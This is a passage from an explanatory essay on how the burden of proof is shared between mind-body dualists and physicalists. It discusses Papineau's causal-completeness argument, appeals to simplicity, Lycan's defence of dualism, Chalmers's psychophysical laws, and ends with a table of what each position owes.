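The rule can't settle what we should believe in the meantime, because following it means presuming both that C-fibres could fire without any pain and that pain could be the firing of C-fibres. Neither is obviously impossible, but they can't both be true if Kripke is right that a true identity could not have been false. In that case, C-fibres could fire without pain only if pain is something else, and then pain could not have been the firing of C-fibres. The rule gives us no way to tell which of the two is really possible. Aijaz and colleagues suggest reading rules like Lycan's as claims about who should present evidence, which avoids the contradiction.

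People can sometimes refute a claim that something is impossible by doing it. Aijaz and colleagues repeat a story about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told him that he had written an essay to show that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. When Steuermann replied that he did, the man said he was lying. Steuermann could have settled the matter by playing a twelve-tone piece from memory. A physicalist can't settle the dispute about consciousness by producing a brain whose owner is in pain, because dualists already agree that there are such brains.

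Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, doubts that any general rule will help. He considers rules that assign the burden according to the form of a claim (as Lycan's does), how strongly people believe it, or what would follow from a mistake, and concludes that they all fail. *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism* (2022) endorses Lycan's reliance on common sense but argues that people who share it can plausibly put the burden of proof about free will on his side.

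### Why dualists seem to have more to prove

Even without a general rule about the burden of proof, physicalists can argue that dualism needs more support. They usually begin by pointing out that scientists have found physical explanations of lightning, digestion and heredity, so it would be surprising if experience were the one exception. In 1959 J. J. C. Smart wrote that he found such an exception "frankly unbelievable", although he admitted that he was largely confessing a faith.

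Smart also disliked the laws that dualists need, which he said had a queer "smell". The basic laws known to physicists relate fairly simple things, such as masses and charges, but a law about pain might have to relate a feeling to an arrangement of billions of neurons. He called non-physical experiences "nomological danglers" ("nomological" means having to do with laws). They dangle if brain processes produce them but they have no effects in return.

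The loss of simplicity was part of what bothered him. Gertler distinguishes two ways in which physicalism might be simpler than dualism. It might need fewer basic kinds of thing, and it might need fewer basic laws, since it wouldn't need special ones for experience. She suspects simplicity is the main reason people feel that dualists start with a heavier burden.

Papineau has an argument that depends less on taste. Gertler sets out its three premises, which we can apply to the burned cook:

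1. Some experiences have physical effects. The pain helps to make the cook run to the tap.
2. All physical effects have full physical causes. The cook's legs move because muscles contract, the muscles contract because of nerve signals, and the signals come from earlier events in the brain.
3. The physical effects of experiences don't always have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
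4. So the pain must be one of the physical causes.

Papineau thinks philosophers took so long to accept this simple argument because the second premise, known as the completeness of physics, lacked good evidence until some way into the twentieth century. Living bodies could have turned out to contain special mental forces, but physiologists eventually studied nerve cells in detail and found no sign of any.

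Dualists can avoid the conclusion only by rejecting a premise, and each choice is awkward. If they reject the first, the pain doesn't cause the cook to run to the tap, or even to say "that hurts". If they reject the second, physical causes don't fully account for some movements. If they reject the third, everything people do because of an experience has two sufficient causes. Gertler compares this to being woken by two alarm clocks going off at once, which happens, but would be strange if it happened to everyone every morning.

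Papineau's argument for physicalism shifts the burden of proof to dualists, who need to say which premise is false and why. But people can be mistaken about how strong his reasons are.

### How far simplicity goes

Gertler replies that simplicity helps us choose between theories only if they fit the data equally well. Dualists argue that physicalism doesn't fit the data, because it leaves out how experiences feel. Someone who rejects the dualists' data just to keep the theory simple needs a reason to think simpler theories are more likely to be true.

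An obvious reason to prefer simple theories is that scientists prefer them and have been very successful. Gertler, following Michael Huemer, thinks this reasoning is circular. On her view, a theory might predict well without being true, and we believe successful theories are true because that is the simplest explanation of their success.

Her first point is right, but it doesn't help the dualist much until we know what the data are. Everyone except an illusionist agrees that the cook's hand hurts. Dualists conclude from this that the hurting isn't physical, but that conclusion isn't part of the data. An identity theorist says the hurting is a brain process and claims to fit the same data with fewer laws. So we have to settle whether a brain process could be the hurting before we can tell how much simplicity matters.

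Her second point would also weaken dualists' case for believing that other people have experiences. One of their best reasons is that a law covering everyone with a brain like one's own is simpler than a law that applies only to oneself. If simplicity had nothing to do with truth, they would lose that reason.

Gertler also argues that physicalists can't rely on observation alone, a point many of them overlook because people often suppose that only dualists reason from their armchairs. Observation can show only what does happen, and physicalism is a claim about what has to happen. Seeing a cat on a mat shows that cats can be on mats, but no number of observations shows that something is impossible. So even a perfect correlation between pain and a brain process would not decide between the two views. In Gertler's example, if lighting candles and reciting the right words at a séance reliably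 summoned spirits, that wouldn't make the spirits physical.

So both dualists and physicalists go beyond the evidence from neuroscience, and a physicalist can't meet the burden of proof just by pointing to brain scans. One side may still go further beyond the evidence than the other, or in a less reasonable direction.

### Is the physical world causally complete?

Gertler thinks Papineau's second premise also depends on a philosophical assumption. If we describe the cook's run to the tap entirely in terms of structure and dynamics, she says, we more or less guarantee that we can explain it in those terms. But the run might also have features that physicists don't describe, and we may need the experience to explain those. To rule this out, Papineau would have to assume that physics captures every aspect of what happens, and no experiment could show that.

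This seems too quick. The movement of a leg is the sort of thing physics describes, but scientists could have found nerve cells firing without enough physical cause, and the fact that they haven't is evidence. And when people say that pain made the cook run, they mean that it made the legs move, not that it explains some hidden aspect of the movement.

Koksvik (2006), in *In Defence of Interactionism*, argues that we have no credible evidence that the physical world is causally complete. Interactionists like him think that experiences are non-physical but affect the body. A common objection is that this would violate the conservation of energy, but Koksvik says that some useful and well-supported versions of the law allow it.

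He is right that a conservation law alone doesn't prove completeness. But interactionists still have to accept that if the pain makes a difference that no physical cause would have made, then at some point a neuron fires when physical causes alone would have left it silent, or at least its chance of firing changes. Balog thinks scientists could in principle discover something like this, though they haven't and she doesn't expect them to. Koksvik opens his thesis with a passage from David Lewis, a physicalist, who praised this kind of dualism for "daring to face empirical refutation". Interactionists could expose their view to refutation by predicting where in the brain physical causes alone can't account for what happens.

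### A materialist defends dualism

Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, reports that after forty years as a materialist he no longer thinks the arguments favour his view. He had taught a seminar in which he played a committed dualist, and he came to believe that the arguments for both dualism and materialism fail. He admits that "I do not proportion my belief to the evidence."

Lycan defends substance dualism, the view that the mind is an immaterial thing. Elsewhere he notes that most dualists today are only property dualists. He thinks property dualism must be slightly easier to defend because it claims less.

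Lycan first objects to Smart's argument that each type of mental state goes with a type of brain state, and that the simplest explanation is that they are the same. Lycan says that hardly any such correlations have turned up. For example, nobody expects to find a pattern of neural activity shared by everyone who believes that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square, since there are no "Frenchman" neurons. But this example is about a belief, and researchers have a better chance of finding a pattern that goes with a simple experience such as a burning pain, at least within one species.

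Lycan also thinks Papineau's argument comes down to simplicity. A dualist can say that the cook's legs move because of a brain process and also because of a non-physical pain, either of which would have been enough. Lycan finds this "silly and stupid", but he says there is no evidence against it and that it only makes the world less simple than it might have been.

However, we rely on simplicity in this way whenever we decide what caused something. If a doctor finds bacteria that fully account for an infection, nobody takes seriously the suggestion that a curse would have caused it anyway. If we had to consider such suggestions until someone produced direct evidence against them, we could never finish explaining anything. The dualist does have one good answer, which is that nobody made up pain to explain the cook's behaviour. Unlike curses, pain is something we know exists, but we don't know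 whether it is a second cause or the same cause under another description.

Lycan adds that quantum physics allows dualists to deny that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Papineau already allows for chance events, because he says that prior physical causes fully determine physical effects "insofar as they are determined at all". A dualist would then have to say that experiences change the probabilities of physical events, which physicists could also look for.

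Lycan still finds dualism very implausible and thinks this reaction may be reasonable, even if it isn't an argument. If he is right, physicalists may go on believing in physicalism, but they can't say that dualists have lost by default.

### A double standard?

Deviatko (2025) argues in *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence* that philosophers hold dualists to a higher standard of evidence than physicalists. He begins with the principle, which Carl Sagan made famous, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He accepts that the success of science makes dualism an extraordinary claim, but he thinks dualists have offered the right sort of evidence, such as the argument that Mary learns a non-physical fact when she leaves her black-and-white room.

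He then looks at how Frank Jackson, who had devised the argument, later came to reject it. Deviatko uses a reconstruction by the philosopher Howard Robinson, which goes roughly like this:

1. If the argument about Mary works and the physical world is causally complete, experiences have no physical effects.
2. But experiences do have physical effects.
3. The success of science obliges us to believe that the physical world is causally complete.
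4. So something is wrong with the argument about Mary.

Robinson complains that this doesn't tell us what is wrong with it. Deviatko sees a double standard, in which dualists need an argument strong enough to overcome a presumption against their view, while physicalists can simply assume that the physical world is causally complete. He doesn't think the difference is always unfair, since dualists do posit something extra. But he wants physicalists to admit that they rely on metaphysics too. In his view, science requires only that we avoid the supernatural, and an irreducible experience that obeys laws of nature need not be supernatural.

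Jackson's way of reasoning is legitimate. Zeno argued that a fast runner could never overtake a slow one, because each time the fast runner reached the place where the slow one had been, the slow one would have moved on a little. People were right to reject this conclusion long before mathematicians could say exactly what was wrong with the argument. They were surer that runners overtake one another than of Zeno's premises.

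But a dualist can reason in the same way. Someone who is surer that Mary learns a new fact than that the physical world is causally complete may conclude that Papineau's argument has a false premise, without knowing which one. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on which premises the person has better reason to believe, and assigning the burden of proof doesn't settle that. Balog finds the two sides so evenly matched that she suggests physicalism and dualism are both true and describe one reality in different terms.

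Daniel Dennett went much further in 2016, when he argued that illusionism should be the default theory of consciousness, given up only if it demonstrably fails. In Frankish's comparison, scientists faced with an apparent psychic power should look for a trick before they add anything to physics. Dennett thought they should treat consciousness the same way.

This is good advice about which research to try. Researchers lose little by looking for the trick, since they will learn something about the brain even if they don't find it. But the advice gives us no reason to believe there is a trick before anyone finds it. Illusionists are cautious about physics, but they deny that pain has a feel, which most people are surer of than of anything in physics. If the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the more outrageous claim, each side will say it falls on the other.

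### What sort of outline does a dualist owe?

A dualist who says only that experience isn't physical has not explained it. Paul Churchland complained that dualism explains almost nothing while neuroscience explains a great deal. Lycan replies that Churchland should compare dualism with its competitor, materialism, which by itself doesn't explain much either. Moreland (2023) also answers the charge, on behalf of those who believe in a soul, in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism*.

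Lycan is right about the comparison, but dualists who believe in psychophysical laws promise more than a denial, and they are the best people to ask what the laws are. Chalmers tried to answer in 1995, in the paper that introduced the hard problem. He proposed three principles:

- The structure of experience matches the structure of the information that the brain makes available for controlling behaviour. If someone can see that two shades of red differ, for example, the brain must register a corresponding difference and be able to use it.
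- Two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same kinds of experience, whatever they are made of.
- Information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential.

Chalmers supported the second principle with a thought experiment. Suppose a silicon circuit did the same job as part of your visual system, but gave you an experience of blue where your neurons give you red. A surgeon installs the circuit beside the neurons, with a switch to change from one to the other, and flips the switch repeatedly as you look at a tomato. Your experience would alternate between red and blue, but you would never notice, because everything that could lead you to think or say "it changed" would go on as before. Chalmers found this very hard to believe, so he concluded that the circuit would give you red too.

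His theory does well on the first two tests of an outline. He keeps to the original target, experience itself, and he says that functional organisation and information, together with certain laws, explain it. His second principle implies that Levine's hydraulic aliens feel pain as we do if their valves are organised in the same way as our neurons, down to a fine enough level of detail.

The third test is harder. A law about systems organised like the cook would explain the cook's pain, but nothing explains the law. Chalmers says that explanation has to stop somewhere, as it does in physics, but that defence applies only to basic laws. He doesn't think his first two principles are basic, so something deeper should explain them. The third principle is his candidate for a basic law, but it is much too vague to predict that a burn throbs instead of itching, or to identify which of the countless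 bits of information in the cook's body go with an experience. Chalmers recognised the problem. He raised the possibility that even a thermostat has some very simple experience, and he called this part of his theory speculative.

He marks these blanks honestly, as the fourth test requires, but it is unclear whether research could fill all of them. Scientists can investigate the first principle in people who can report what they see, but they can't check the second that way. A system with the same functional organisation as the cook would say the same things about its pain whether or not the principle was true, and even the person with the switch in their head couldn't tell. So the principle has to rest on arguments like the one about the switch.

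Newton could not explain why bodies attract one another, but he could say how strongly they do. If you double the distance between two bodies, the force between them falls to a quarter. With that law he could account for the orbits of the planets and the main features of the tides, and other people could check his results. When nineteenth-century physicists couldn't explain electricity and magnetism mechanically, they treated charge as basic and found exact equations for how it behaves. Both cases support Chalmers's view that a science can add something basic and still make progress. But people accepted these additions because they came with precise laws, and no dualist has yet stated a precise law for even one experience.

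The complaint that dualists offer only the form of a theory is partly right. Chalmers has said what kind of law he is looking for and has given two rough constraints on it. That is a fair start on explaining why experiences differ, but it lacks the most important law, the one that would explain why there is any experience. Many physicalists are in a similar position. An identity theorist who says that pain is some brain process, but can't say which one or how it could be pain, has also given only the form of an answer.

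"Dualism" and "physicalism" each cover several claims that need different kinds of support, so it is more useful to ask what support someone must give for a particular claim than to ask which side has the burden of proof.

| Claim | Who makes it | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| The physical facts necessitate experience. | Physicalists | A reason to think the connection could not have failed, since finding that the two always go together isn't enough |
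| Pain is a certain brain process. | Identity theorists | Evidence for that process over its rivals, and some idea of how it could be pain if they claim to have explained pain |
| Every physical effect has a full physical cause. | Papineau | Evidence from physics and physiology |
| We should prefer physicalism because it is simpler. | Smart | A reason to think that physicalism fits the data as well as dualism does |
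| Experience could not be physical. | Dualists who argue from zombies or Mary | A defence of the step from what we can conceive or know to what is possible |
| Laws of nature connect brain states with experiences. | Chalmers | Laws precise enough to turn out wrong |
| Non-physical experiences change what the body does. | Koksvik | A prediction about where physical causes fall short |
| Experiences have no physical effects. | Some dualists | An account of how we can know and talk about our experiences |
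| Pain only seems to have a feel. | Dennett and other illusionists | A detailed account of how the brain produces the illusion |
| Nobody has even an outline of an explanation. | Block and Stalnaker | A standard for outlines, and reasons why the existing theories don't meet it |
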